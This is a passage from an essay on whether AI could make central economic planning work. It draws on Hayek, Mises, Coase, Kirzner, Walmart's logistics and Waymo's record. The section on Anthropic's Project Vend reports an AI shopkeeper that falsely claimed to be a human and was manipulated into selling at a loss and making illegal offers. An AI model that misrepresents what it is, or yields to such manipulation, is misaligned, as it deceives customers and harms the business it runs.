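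Driverless cars avoid this difficulty because their software learns from driving data, so nobody has to put the skill into words. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was providing 500,000 rides a week by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found that its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, versus 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026).

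Polanyi may still have been right that some knowledge cannot be put into words. The organisation theorist Tsoukas argues that tacit knowledge cannot be translated into explicit knowledge at all, and that management writers misread Polanyi when they assume it can. But a planner doesn't need a translation if a machine can acquire the skill and engineers can copy the machine. In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) call the result "tacit machine knowledge", which is as hard to explain as a person's skill but can spread as software.

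Their main example is NotCo, a company that makes plant-based versions of animal foods. Its AI system, Giuseppe, searches for mixtures of plants that taste and behave like the original. One early recipe for milk included dill, and the milk came out green. Giuseppe had found useful properties in dill, but it had no data showing that people don't expect milk to be green. NotCo's chefs and food scientists made and tasted its recipes and fed their judgements back into the system. By 2021, more than twenty of them were testing over a hundred recipes a month. The milk that eventually reached the shops contained pineapple and cabbage. NotCo now offers Giuseppe to other food companies.

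Some of the chefs' judgement moved into a machine, and from there to other firms, without anyone writing it down as rules. But the transfer took years of work by people in a kitchen, and it depended on somebody noticing what was missing. That was easy when the milk was green, but a planner that was slightly wrong about thousands of products might not notice for a long time.

### Rare cases and unrecorded facts

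Driving is relatively easy to transfer to AI because millions of people have much the same skill, and a company can learn it from any of them. Hayek's examples involve a different kind of knowledge, such as that of an estate agent who knows almost nothing except temporary opportunities (quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*). The agent could describe such an opportunity in one sentence, but the knowledge is local because few people have heard of the opportunity and it will soon be gone.

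Some tacit knowledge is widespread, such as how to drive, and some local knowledge is easy to state, such as the news that a flat is about to become vacant. AI has made the most progress with tacit skills that many people share. To collect facts that are easy to state but known to few, a planner needs reports and sensors more than intelligence. A shopkeeper's feel for a particular street is both tacit and local, so the planner would need years of records from that street and a machine able to learn from them.

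Waymo has had trouble with both rare situations and facts of the moment. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state then banned the cars from its freeways, and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every city. A year earlier, the company's co-chief executive had called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

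A road crew knows which lanes it has closed. If every crew reported its closures to a shared map, self-driving cars could avoid them without becoming more intelligent. Human drivers usually manage without the map because they can make sense of an unfamiliar arrangement of cones. Better AI might do the same, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to need fewer and fewer examples. AI that can do most human thinking should have much less trouble with rare cases. But however intelligent the AI, a planner would not know about a closed lane if it had neither a report of the closure nor a camera there.

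Rare cases also show an advantage of keeping a skill in one place. In May 2026 a police officer waved a Waymo car to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes how the company later sent a correction to all 4,488 of its cars. A human driver who made this mistake would probably learn from it, but other drivers would not. But every Waymo car had the fault until the correction arrived, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes.

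A planner could put a copy of one AI in every shop and depot, much as Waymo's cars each steer themselves using the same company software. Each copy would serve as what Hayek called the "man on the spot", receiving local information as it arose and acting on it at once. But if a grocery in Leeds could sell ten more crates of apples, its copy would have no information about whether a shop in Hull needed them more. The copies would have to send each other some measure of what a crate was worth, as Hayek thought prices did.

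Some facts never reach a decision-maker because the people who know them don't realise that they matter. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who knows that part of a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical compromise and has no reason to mention it to the manager responsible for privacy, who would consider it important but doesn't know to ask. Gogoll argues that this happens even when everyone means well. An AI that could read all of the company's code might find the problem when both the developer and the manager had missed it, but it would have less chance of finding a fact that exists only in someone's memory.

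### Knowledge that headquarters can share

AI can also carry knowledge from the centre to local businesses. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb's published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, points out that a franchise's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge about areas such as marketing and supply chains. Much of what the local outlets do is already in the franchise manual, so AI might do more to bring headquarters' skills to the outlets than the reverse. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

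In the model, if AI lets a manager achieve more alone, α rises, and so does the threshold for central ownership. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process information from all of them, increasing α from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the threshold from about 1.4 to about 2.0. AI therefore strengthens the case for both central and local ownership, and the result depends on whether it helps headquarters or the managers more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can flow outwards from the centre, but think central ownership will still prevail where local businesses depend heavily on one another.

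Goldfarb doubts that too, because coordination does not always require ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, a company that provides software for online shops, give small sellers logistics, payments and analysis, while the sellers decide what to offer. In the model, λ is a gain from putting the assets under one owner. If independent cafés could get most of that gain by subscribing to a service, anyone would have much less reason to buy them. Goldfarb's argument also requires advanced AI to be widely available, which is not certain.

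He is also uneasy about the step from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, although he says this is not his field and leaves it for others to judge. He adds that if the step is valid, then by the same reasoning AI could bring about a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism".

He has good reasons for his unease. In the model, the parties jointly choose central ownership only if it makes them better off as a group. A state can take over an industry even if this condition isn't met. The café chain can also rely on market prices for flour and coffee, as other large firms do. A planner for the whole economy would have to compute the values of such goods itself, and the model does not include that problem.

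Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model compares a company that owns its outlets with one that franchises them. It assumes that the two managers cannot do business with each other unless headquarters takes part, so its alternative to central control is not a market. Real cafés can lend each other staff or buy from the same baker without a common owner. A result in favour of company ownership therefore does not show that a planned economy would outperform a market one.

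### Knowledge that people can withhold

Even where AI could learn what people know, they may prefer not to share it. Hayek's estate agent makes a living from information that other people lack. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to share employees' tacit knowledge, compares a single company server with a system that leaves the knowledge in separate places. Colleagues can consult the server while the expert is asleep, but the paper cites earlier research suggesting that employees' willingness to write things down for a central store depends on trust. It also cites a study in which workplace monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more knowledge sharing, while monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect. The paper tests only whether its own design is technically workable, so it is not evidence that either system would lead people to share more.

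Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), the July statement that cited Hayek, argues that a central AI that copied a chef's or shopkeeper's knowledge would have only a snapshot, because they keep learning from their work. The company accepts that intelligence is enough in chess and mathematics, where people can state a fixed goal exactly and no information is hidden, but it believes that elsewhere AI has to learn alongside the people who do the work. It makes tools for customising AI models, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

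Driving suggests that the company draws the line too narrowly. Roads are full of hidden information, yet cars that share one company's software crash less often than people do. It also matters less that a snapshot goes out of date if the planner can take a new one every day. The stronger part of the argument is that knowledge comes from doing the work. Thinking Machines mentions that in 2014 Toyota put skilled craftsmen back on its production lines, because somebody had to know enough to teach the machines. If a planner replaced all its chefs, its recipes might stop improving. Advanced AI could avoid this if it learned from its own cooking, but it would still need people to tell it whether they liked the food.

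Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, expect AI to make central planning easier and more effective. But they think a complete victory for central planning would be much harder than it looks, because so much of what people know isn't on the internet or in other training data. A company with superhuman AI could still miss the demand for a coffee shop on a street where everyone talks about wanting one. To capture all such knowledge, they write, a planner would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", a spy in every café and perhaps a probe in every brain.

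Drago and Laine regard this as a reason for hope. Planners have often tried to make people easier to observe, and people have resisted because they could see they were losing power. If people's tacit knowledge stays valuable and hard to collect, those in power will still need them. Drago and Laine therefore want to build AI that each person trains on their own knowledge and controls, so that it makes that person more useful instead of replacing them.

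Withholding knowledge from planners works best while people still do much of the work. If a baker refuses to explain how she judges the dough, the planner's bread will be worse. But if machines take over the baking, they will learn to judge dough themselves, and whoever runs them won't need to ask her. She will still know things about her own life that the planner doesn't, such as what she would like to eat and what she plans to do next year. The planner would want that information too, but withholding it would give her less power than withholding a skill the bakery depended on.

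The planner might also be willing to do without local knowledge. Drago and Laine note that someone could use superhuman AI to take over the world without being able to run it well, just as many governments have ruled territories they badly mismanaged. People who withheld their knowledge could make a plan perform worse but might not be able to stop a government from imposing it.

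## Do Walmart and Amazon show that planning works at scale?

Some very large companies already move goods by instruction instead of by price. In *We’re Not Defending Walmart, We’re Just Intrigued*, an extract from their book *The People's Republic of Walmart*, Phillips and Rozworski (2019) describe Walmart as "a vast planned economy" and conclude that planning works. If they are right, companies have already overcome the obstacles that Mises and Hayek described.

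### Goods that flow by fiat

Phillips and Rozworski are socialists who loathe Walmart for its low wages and union busting but admire its logistics. According to Jacobin's *Yes, a Planned Economy Can Actually Work* (2019), managers inside the company give orders and "goods flow by fiat". Stores do not have to outbid each other for nappies from a warehouse, for instance. If Walmart were a country, its economy would be about as large as Switzerland's. A sympathetic review, the Socialist Party's *People's Republic of Walmart*, quotes their book's central claim that if planning fails in Mises's theory but works in practice, something must be wrong with the theory.

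*The People's Republic of Walmart* contrasts Walmart with Sears, an older American retailer whose chief executive, Edward Lampert, made its departments compete in an internal market. The departments withheld information from each other and duplicated work, and Sears went bankrupt. Walmart, by contrast, shared information even with its suppliers.

Phillips and Rozworski accept that Walmart's planners use market prices and that competition forces the company to cut costs. But they point out that firms now also have much direct information about what people want and where resources go. A planner could, for example, route lorries to reduce carbon emissions as well as cost. They admit it is hard to say how much cotton is worth in steel, but think people could settle such questions democratically. They do not want Walmart to run as it does now under a new owner, because they regard it as a dictatorship.

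### Why there are firms at all

The economist Ronald Coase came across the same puzzle as a student in 1931. Lenin had said that the Soviet economy would run as one big factory, and many Western economists replied that this was impossible. Yet managers in the West ran factories, some of them extremely large, by giving orders. Coase (1991) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, that he had found the answer by the summer of 1932.

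*The Nature of the Firm* (1937) explains that using prices has costs. Buyers have to find out what the prices are, negotiate, and draw up a contract for each exchange. Long-term contracts are awkward because buyers do not yet know exactly what they will need. A baker who hired all her help this way would have to negotiate a new contract whenever she wanted someone to clean an oven or serve a customer. Instead, she makes one contract with an employee, who agrees to follow her instructions, within limits, for a wage. Economists now call the costs she avoids transaction costs.

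Coase then asked why one big firm did not produce everything. As a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost more to organise, and managers may make more mistakes about where to use resources. The firm may also have to pay workers more if they would rather run their own small business. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction costs as much as making it on the market or having another firm organise it. It reaches this point sooner if its work is varied or spread over many places, or if prices often change.

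By this account, every market economy contains some planning, and competition determines how much. Walmart is large because its managers can coordinate warehouses and stores more cheaply than separate wholesalers and shopkeepers could. This does not mean they could do the same for dairies, steel mills and hospitals.

### What AI does to Coase's costs

Coase added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market. The telephone, for example, helps a head office direct distant branches, which favours larger firms, but it also helps a buyer contact several suppliers, which favours smaller ones.

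AI is likely to work in both directions too. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents, systems that act for someone over many steps. Such agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them, at very low cost. A firm could then buy in more of what it now does itself. But the agents might cause congestion, for example by flooding sellers with enquiries, and sellers might make their prices harder to compare.

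AI could also reduce the costs that stop firms from growing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, so a firm using them might manage a much wider range of activities. Good advice from AI might prevent some of the mistakes that Coase expected large firms to make. And a firm that relied on AI for most of its work would have less need to attract people who would rather be their own boss.

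*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of legal services, expresses the trade-off as a formula. A company should do a certain type of legal work itself if the number of jobs it has each year is at least:

F / (p − c)

Here F is the fixed annual cost of keeping the necessary expertise in-house, p is the price an outside firm charges for each job, and c is the in-house cost of each job. If F is $100,000, p is $1,000 and c is $500, the threshold is 200 jobs a year. If AI halves both in-house costs, the threshold falls to about 67, and more companies do the work themselves. If it halves the outside price as well, the threshold goes back up to 200, so AI could make legal work much cheaper without changing who does it. If AI helps only the outside firms, and their price falls to $600, the threshold rises to 1,000.

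### Central control at Mrs. Fields and Walmart

Companies were using software to move decisions to headquarters long before today's AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mrs. Fields, a cookie chain that introduced such a system in the 1980s. It forecast the number of customers at each shop and issued instructions about when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to emphasise, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

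From 1987, Walmart linked every store to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through what was then the largest private satellite network in the United States. Head office could see each store's sales of each product in real time. In 1991 the company launched Retail Link, which automatically generated restocking orders for each store and gave suppliers the same live data. Central managers, each in charge of a category of goods, decided which items a store would stock and how much of each, and negotiated with the manufacturers.

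One set of rules could serve every Mrs. Fields shop because the shops all sold much the same things. Walmart showed that central control could also work with far more varied stock. But its managers mostly decided how much of an existing product to send to an existing store. They largely left manufacturers to work out how to make the product and from what.

### Fewer and larger retailers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to produce larger firms and more concentrated industries, and argue that information technology has already begun to do so. In US retailing, the share of the four largest firms rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This is probably an average across types of retailing, because the four largest companies have well under 40 per cent of all US retail sales. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982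 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the whole private sector, the top-four share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) describes Walmart's effect on Independence, Iowa. In 1985, its first full year there, Walmart sold $10 million of goods, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Walmart therefore seems to have taken most of its sales from other local shops, a dozen of which closed over the next four years.

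Computers are only one possible cause of such changes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research by Smith and Ocampo, who found that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. A chain that opens in more towns can raise the national figure even if shoppers in each town have as many shops to choose from as before. Private-equity firms have also bought small businesses and merged them. These "add-on" deals grew from 43 per cent of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 per cent in 2020. Information technology may have made both kinds of expansion easier, so the causes are hard to separate.

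Small shops were also losing market share before Walmart had its satellite network. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that "mom-and-pop" firms made 70 per cent of US retail sales in 1948 and 39 per cent in 1997. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite another study that puts single-shop retailers' share at roughly half in 1977. If the two measures are comparable, about 20 points of the 31-point fall had happened by 1977.

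Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, more in sales than in staff, but this may be partly because successful firms can afford more computers. We also can't infer from a high market share who makes the decisions inside a company, since a large chain may still let its store managers choose what to stock.

### Does AI move decisions upwards?

In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recommended future research on whether AI centralises decisions inside the firms that adopt it, and more recent work has not settled the question. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares ChatGPT use across levels of seniority in established firms, but the people who use AI most may not be the ones who make the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes but does not test the hypothesis that, in firms that stay centralised, better AI and more data will concentrate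 decisions further and leave most workers with less autonomy.

Knowledge at Wharton describes a theoretical model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim that casts doubt on the common view that technology gives lower-level managers more authority. In the model, firms that are already centralised are more likely to automate. If so, a survey might find that firms with more AI are more centralised even if AI did not centralise them, so researchers would need to know how each firm made decisions before it adopted AI.

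There are also reasons to expect decisions to move down the hierarchy. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites earlier research in which information technology decentralised firms, and a model in which easier communication made them flatter. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which workers handle routine problems and pass exceptions to someone who knows more. In the model, sufficiently advanced AI lets the least knowledgeable workers take those exceptions to a machine instead of a human expert. A junior employee might then settle more cases without asking a manager. But if head office controlled the AI's advice, it could still influence each decision.

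### From a company to a country

Even if AI did centralise companies, a company's planners can use prices from outside markets, which a state's planners would lack. Kónya (2020), in *Planned Economy and Economic Planning*, a critical review of Phillips and Rozworski's book, repeats Mises's point that a company can plan because it has these prices. For example, a retailer can compare rents, wages and the cost of diesel when choosing between a warehouse near a city and one further out.

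Kónya calls Walmart and Amazon "wide but thin slices" of the economy. They sell a huge number of products, but they mainly connect producers with consumers. Mises's objection was about capital goods, not the distribution of consumer goods. The comparison with Switzerland is also misleading if it compares Walmart's sales with Switzerland's GDP, as seems likely. About three-quarters of what customers pay Walmart goes to its suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value that a country adds.

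Outside prices also become scarcer as a company grows. If Walmart bought one dairy, it could still compare the cost of that dairy's milk with what other dairies charged, but if it bought every dairy, it would have no outside price for comparison. A company that absorbed the entire economy would face Mises's problem in full, so the success of companies within markets is a poor guide to how it would perform.

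Companies also have rivals and can go bankrupt. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, note that around 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and that only about half of the US businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They argue that markets produce plenty of waste but have outperformed central planning because they correct it quickly. Econlib adds that competing distributors can try different trade-offs and learn from their profits which was best. The Sears example supports both this argument and Phillips and Rozworski's. Lampert's internal market may have been a mistake, but shoppers could go elsewhere, whereas a state monopoly that made the same mistake might have survived for decades on taxes.

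### Allocation without prices

Even if these objections are correct, prices do not coordinate everything a firm does. Coase agreed with the economist Evan Durbin that business managers have to solve the same kinds of problems as economic planners. Walmart can assign shelf space, lorries and shifts without holding an auction for each. In a passage Kónya quotes, Phillips and Rozworski add that Amazon's modellers look for the best approximation to a perfect plan that they can compute in the time available.

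Kónya goes too far in answering that a planned economy would have nothing precise to approximate, because a fully informed planner with a clear goal could approximate the best plan and its shadow prices. But Walmart has not had to calculate what steel is worth to the whole economy, because it can look up the price. Its experience is good evidence that a head office can track and coordinate a huge number of products, but weak evidence that it could value their inputs without markets.

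Coase also wrote that a state imposes planning on an industry, whereas firms arise voluntarily because they are a more efficient way to organise production. Walmart could try to buy more of its suppliers and plan their production too, but it mostly shares data with them and leaves them independent. If AI makes running a supplier cheaper than bargaining with one, we should expect Walmart and its rivals to start buying their suppliers.

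## Can AI replace what competition discovers?

Walmart's planners can work out how much shampoo to send to each store because shoppers already buy it. Before anyone sold that shampoo, there were no sales figures, and shoppers could only have guessed whether they would want it. A planner who collected everything people know would still not know whether they would buy a new product, because that fact comes into existence only when someone takes the risk of offering it for sale.

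### Competition as a search

Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of his 1968 lecture, compares markets with sports events, exams and poetry prizes, which nobody would hold if they knew in advance who would win. Hayek complained that economic theory starts from a given stock of scarce goods, although people discover through competition which things are scarce, how valuable they are and even which things count as goods. If firms already knew all this, competition would be a very wasteful way to organise production.

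Scientists mostly look for lasting regularities, while businesses discover more temporary facts, such as whether people in one town will pay for fresh bread at midnight this year. Prices direct people's attention to such possibilities. A baker who sees what late-night food sells for has a reason to wonder whether she could supply it.

Hayek accepted that discovering things through competition costs a lot. He agreed that an economy could produce more if someone could enter into a computer all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. He thought no known method could do this, so the fair comparison was with an economy in which the authorities decide who may produce what. He also admitted that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter, because we don't know what there was to discover. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't,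 and he thought the competitive ones had clearly done better. By his standard, we would also have to test planning with advanced AI by comparing societies that use it with societies that rely on competition.

### The marbles and the Walkman

Israel Kirzner, an economist who studied under Mises, asked who makes these discoveries. The Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who cannot soothe her teething child. A travelling salesman sells her a colourful toy for five dollars, and the child calms down. She then sees that the toy is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She already had the facts, which Kirzner called information-knowledge, but she lacked action-knowledge, the kind that prompts a person to act. In his view, an entrepreneur is someone alert enough to notice such opportunities.

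Kirzner's *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984) applies this idea to planners. A man who knows he lacks a telephone number can search for it, but he may not realise that it is on the list beside his telephone, or that the person he wants to ring is in the same room. He cannot plan a search for something he doesn't know he is missing. Central planners face this difficulty across a whole economy.

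In a market, people can profit by correcting such oversights. Suppose apples cost 30p in one town and 60p in the next, and it costs 10p to move an apple between them. Anyone who notices can make 20p an apple, and their trade will narrow the price gap. Kirzner thought that even wrong prices were useful, because the chance to profit from them leads people to correct them.

Leonid Hurwicz, who had attended classes by both Hayek and Mises and had also learned from Lange, commented on Kirzner's article and gave the verdict "not proven". He pointed out that firms and households also act on incomplete information, and that there are well-developed theories of rational behavior under uncertainty. Economists had also found theoretical markets in which prices never settle, even with perfect competition. He added that inventions can benefit people other than the inventor, one of the situations in which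 he knew of no reason to expect a free market to give the best result.

The marbles are an easy case for AI. A parent can now describe the problem to a chatbot and get a list of household objects to try. A system that knew what was in the kitchen could have suggested the marbles before the salesman knocked. Kirzner gave advertising a similar role. In a passage reproduced in Mises Wire's *Kirzner on Knowledge vs. Information*, he argues that to act on their own preferences, consumers need both information and alertness to what it means for them.

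The Walkman is a harder case. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections. Sony's market research suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, even a portable one. The Cosmos Institute argues that better surveys would not have helped, since people came to want a Walkman partly because it existed.

This is a good argument against relying on surveys, but Morita had a different kind of evidence. He had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. A camera on the beach would have recorded the same stereos, and an AI studying the footage might also have thought of the Walkman. But neither the AI nor Morita could have been sure the idea was good without making some Walkmans and trying to sell them.

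### Can AI have the idea?

Critics of AI planning often combine two claims that need different evidence. One is that AI cannot create anything new, and the other is that people learn what buyers value only by offering it to them.

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, rely mainly on the claim about buyers. They start with Alibaba founder Jack Ma's prediction that big data and AI would let planners find "the invisible hand of the market". They reply that Ma and others are repeating Lange's mistake of treating the economy as a computation (reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*). They accept that a planner with perfect knowledge of an unchanging economy would have no calculation problem, but such an economy would also have no innovation or new opportunities (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will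 AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible*, 2023). Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, object that technological advances do have important implications for whether planning is feasible.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint from February 2026, argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, cannot generate the knowledge about the future that entrepreneurs create by acting under uncertainty. On its account, these models compress patterns in data that markets have produced. The preprint also analyses 127 AI companies from 2022 to 2024 and finds that dependence on a model provider and frequent changes of direction help to predict which ones survive. This is evidence about how AI companies fare in a market, but it does not test whether a planner could manage without a market.

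Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that AI cannot replace entrepreneurs because it cannot set itself new goals. A speed camera merely acts when a car passes too fast. A chess program can react by choosing how to win, but it cannot decide to do something else. A person can leave the office and go to the lake. Martinelli calls agents that can set new goals "proactive" and thinks only human beings qualify. Entrepreneurs need this ability because their goals change what is relevant to them. Someone who decides to import copper, for example, now has a reason to care about shipping in the Suez Canal. AI systems get their goals from developers, data or users, and governments get theirs from their members, so he concludes that a planned economy would have nobody to do an entrepreneur's job.

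AI's discoveries in mathematics contradict the claim that it cannot originate anything new. The fast algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI published in November 2026 was not in any training data, since nobody had known whether such an algorithm existed. Martinelli could reply that mathematicians had set the question, but he writes that entrepreneurs also begin with a general aim, profit, and create "new proxy goals" in pursuit of it. An AI told to make money would have to do the same. In a footnote, he dismisses the possibility of an AI with goals of its own, partly because he considers the human mind too complex to model. This is a weak reason to assume limits on what AI will do, since AI has solved problems that human mathematicians could not, without anyone first modelling the human mind.

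His argument is stronger when it is about rules. The managers of state factories are human and could set new goals, but he thinks they cannot act as entrepreneurs because they have to follow the plan. The same would be true of an AI. A planner could ask an AI to invent products, but for the AI to act as an entrepreneur, the planner would also have to let it use resources in ways the plan did not provide for.

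Martinelli also holds planners to an unreasonably high standard. He says a planner for a town of 1,000 people would have to give each person the exact car, or other product, that they would have chosen in a free market. Markets don't give people everything they might have chosen either, since buyers can choose only from the models that carmakers guessed would sell.

Even an AI with many good ideas would not know which products people would value. Boettke and colleagues point out that an innovation creates wealth only if it is economically viable as well as technically possible, and they think it has to pass the test of trade. AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute the claim that we learn what buyers value by offering it to them, because a mathematician can check a proof without asking whether anyone likes it.

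### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has tested whether AI can run a business. Its report *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set up the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock and set prices.

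In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions given to Claudius. It was to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

In a December 2025 post announcing a second phase, Anthropic acknowledged that Claudius had not done particularly well. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Mischievous employees also persuaded it to sell them products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated summary from the same month, reported that machines in offices and newsrooms had lost over $1,000 and that users had talked the AI into giving away stock and making illegal offers.

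Few shopkeepers would have guessed that office workers wanted tungsten cubes, but Claudius discovered this by selling some. Because it sold them below cost, however, it did not learn whether customers valued the cubes more than the resources that went into them. Claudius could see wholesale prices but failed to use them well, which is different from the problem that Mises described.

These losses are weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because Sonnet 3.7 is far behind current models and some of its customers were trying to trick it. A good test of discovery would also need more than one shop. Researchers could give fifty AI systems and fifty people the same starting money, let them sell whatever they liked, and see which group found more products it could sell at a profit.

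In a later trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, copies of Claude traded goods with one another on behalf of employees. One employee had told an agent that it could buy itself a gift for under five dollars, and it offered three dollars for nineteen ping-pong balls. The exchange suggests that AI agents can handle ordinary haggling. But a planner would have to interpret their trades carefully, because this offer does not show how much any person wanted ping-pong balls.

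### Prices without owners

Karadimas (2023) contrasts Mises with Hayek in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*. On this reading, Mises tied the knowledge needed for calculation to private property itself, while Hayek thought there was also a problem of local knowledge, which can arise even where property is private.

Their followers still disagree about what entrepreneurs contribute. In *Alertness, Action, and the Antecedents of Entrepreneurship*, Foss and Klein (2010) object to Kirzner's emphasis on discovery and argue that entrepreneurs act, and that their role is tied to ownership. A Mises Institute article criticizes Kirzner's theory for including profits and missed profits but no losses, and notes that Mises wrote much more about uncertainty than about alertness.

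This disagreement affects what AI could do for a planner. If entrepreneurs mainly notice opportunities, more intelligence should help, and AI could give a planner plenty of it. But if people also need to risk their own property on a guess, and lose it when they are wrong, a planner would need a substitute for ownership. The planner might try shadow prices, a simulated market or AI agents that trade on its behalf.

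Shadow prices measure what the planner gives up by making one thing instead of another. In the earlier example, the planner rejected soap that it valued at 3.5 because the inputs were worth 4. The February preprint's claim that only competitive bidding can reveal opportunity costs is therefore wrong, at least for a planner that knows its recipes, stocks and goals. But the figure of 3.5 was a guess about a product that nobody had used. If people would have valued the soap at 5, rejecting it was a mistake that the planner's calculations would not reveal.

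Mises was mainly concerned with capital goods, which are harder to value than consumer goods like soap. A soap factory may last thirty years, so its value depends on what people will want long after it opens and on whether someone invents a better way to wash. In a market, people who disagree about this can bid against each other for the factory. A buyer who thinks the others are too pessimistic can outbid them, and loses money if they were right, whereas a planner's shadow price would reflect only the planner's forecast.

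A planner could include more than one forecast by simulating a market in which artificial firms and customers trade. Martinelli says the attraction is that such a system could replay the economy hundreds of times a second and avoid the cost of trial and error in the real one. This might work well for a new flavour of yoghurt, but artificial customers based on Sony's surveys would have rejected the Walkman in every run. The planner could use better evidence about how people behave, but more runs would not correct a wrong assumption.

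AI agents could trade real goods instead. A planner might give a thousand agents separate budgets and let them bid for steel and machines, then sell what they make to the public. The planner would increase the budgets of agents that made a profit and cut those of agents that made a loss. These changes would move resources away from bad judges even if the agents did not fear poverty as a human owner might. But the agents would need to judge differently from one another, because a thousand copies of one model with the same information might all make the same bad investment.

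Prices would carry real information as long as losses shrank an agent's budget, so Mises's objection that prices in trade between state enterprises are arbitrary unless the enterprises own their assets is too strong here. But the planner could change the budgets whenever it liked. If it rescued an agent because it approved of the agent's steel mill, other agents would start bidding for whatever the planner favoured. If it could not intervene, the agents would have something close to property, and they would decide what the economy produced.

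AI therefore answers part of Mises's argument, because it can help a planner compare known projects in a common unit without a market for capital goods. But when a project's value is still a matter of opinion, the planner must either impose its own opinion or let others risk resources on theirs.

### Trials run by a planner

A planner can find out whether people like a product without relying on private firms. It could sell a new soap in twenty shops, at a price that covers the value of its inputs, and see whether anyone bought it again. Companies already test products this way. With advanced AI, a planner could design far more products and run far more trials than a human ministry could.

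A planner would also have an advantage when a trial succeeded. A private firm may keep its recipe secret or patent it, so other factories may go on making worse soap for years. Hayek thought competition eventually forces them to imitate the improvement. A planner could send the recipe to every factory on the same day. It could also fund inventions that a private firm would neglect because most of the benefit would go to others.

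What it would lack is a large number of independent backers. Boettke and colleagues describe each business venture as a conjecture that consumers may refute, and argue that central planning leaves fewer people to recognise problems and solutions. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a good but strange idea has a 5 per cent chance of appealing to any one backer. With a single planner, the chance that it gets a trial is 5 per cent. With fifty independent backers, the chance that at least one of them supports it is:

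1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent

Having many backers also means more bad ideas get a trial. If a bad idea has a 2 per cent chance of appealing to each backer, it has about a 64 per cent chance of winning support from at least one of the fifty. The extra failures may be worth paying for, because a backer can stop a failed trial after a few months, whereas people may use a successful product for decades. But this depends on trials being cheap compared with the gains, and testing a new type of nuclear reactor is expensive.

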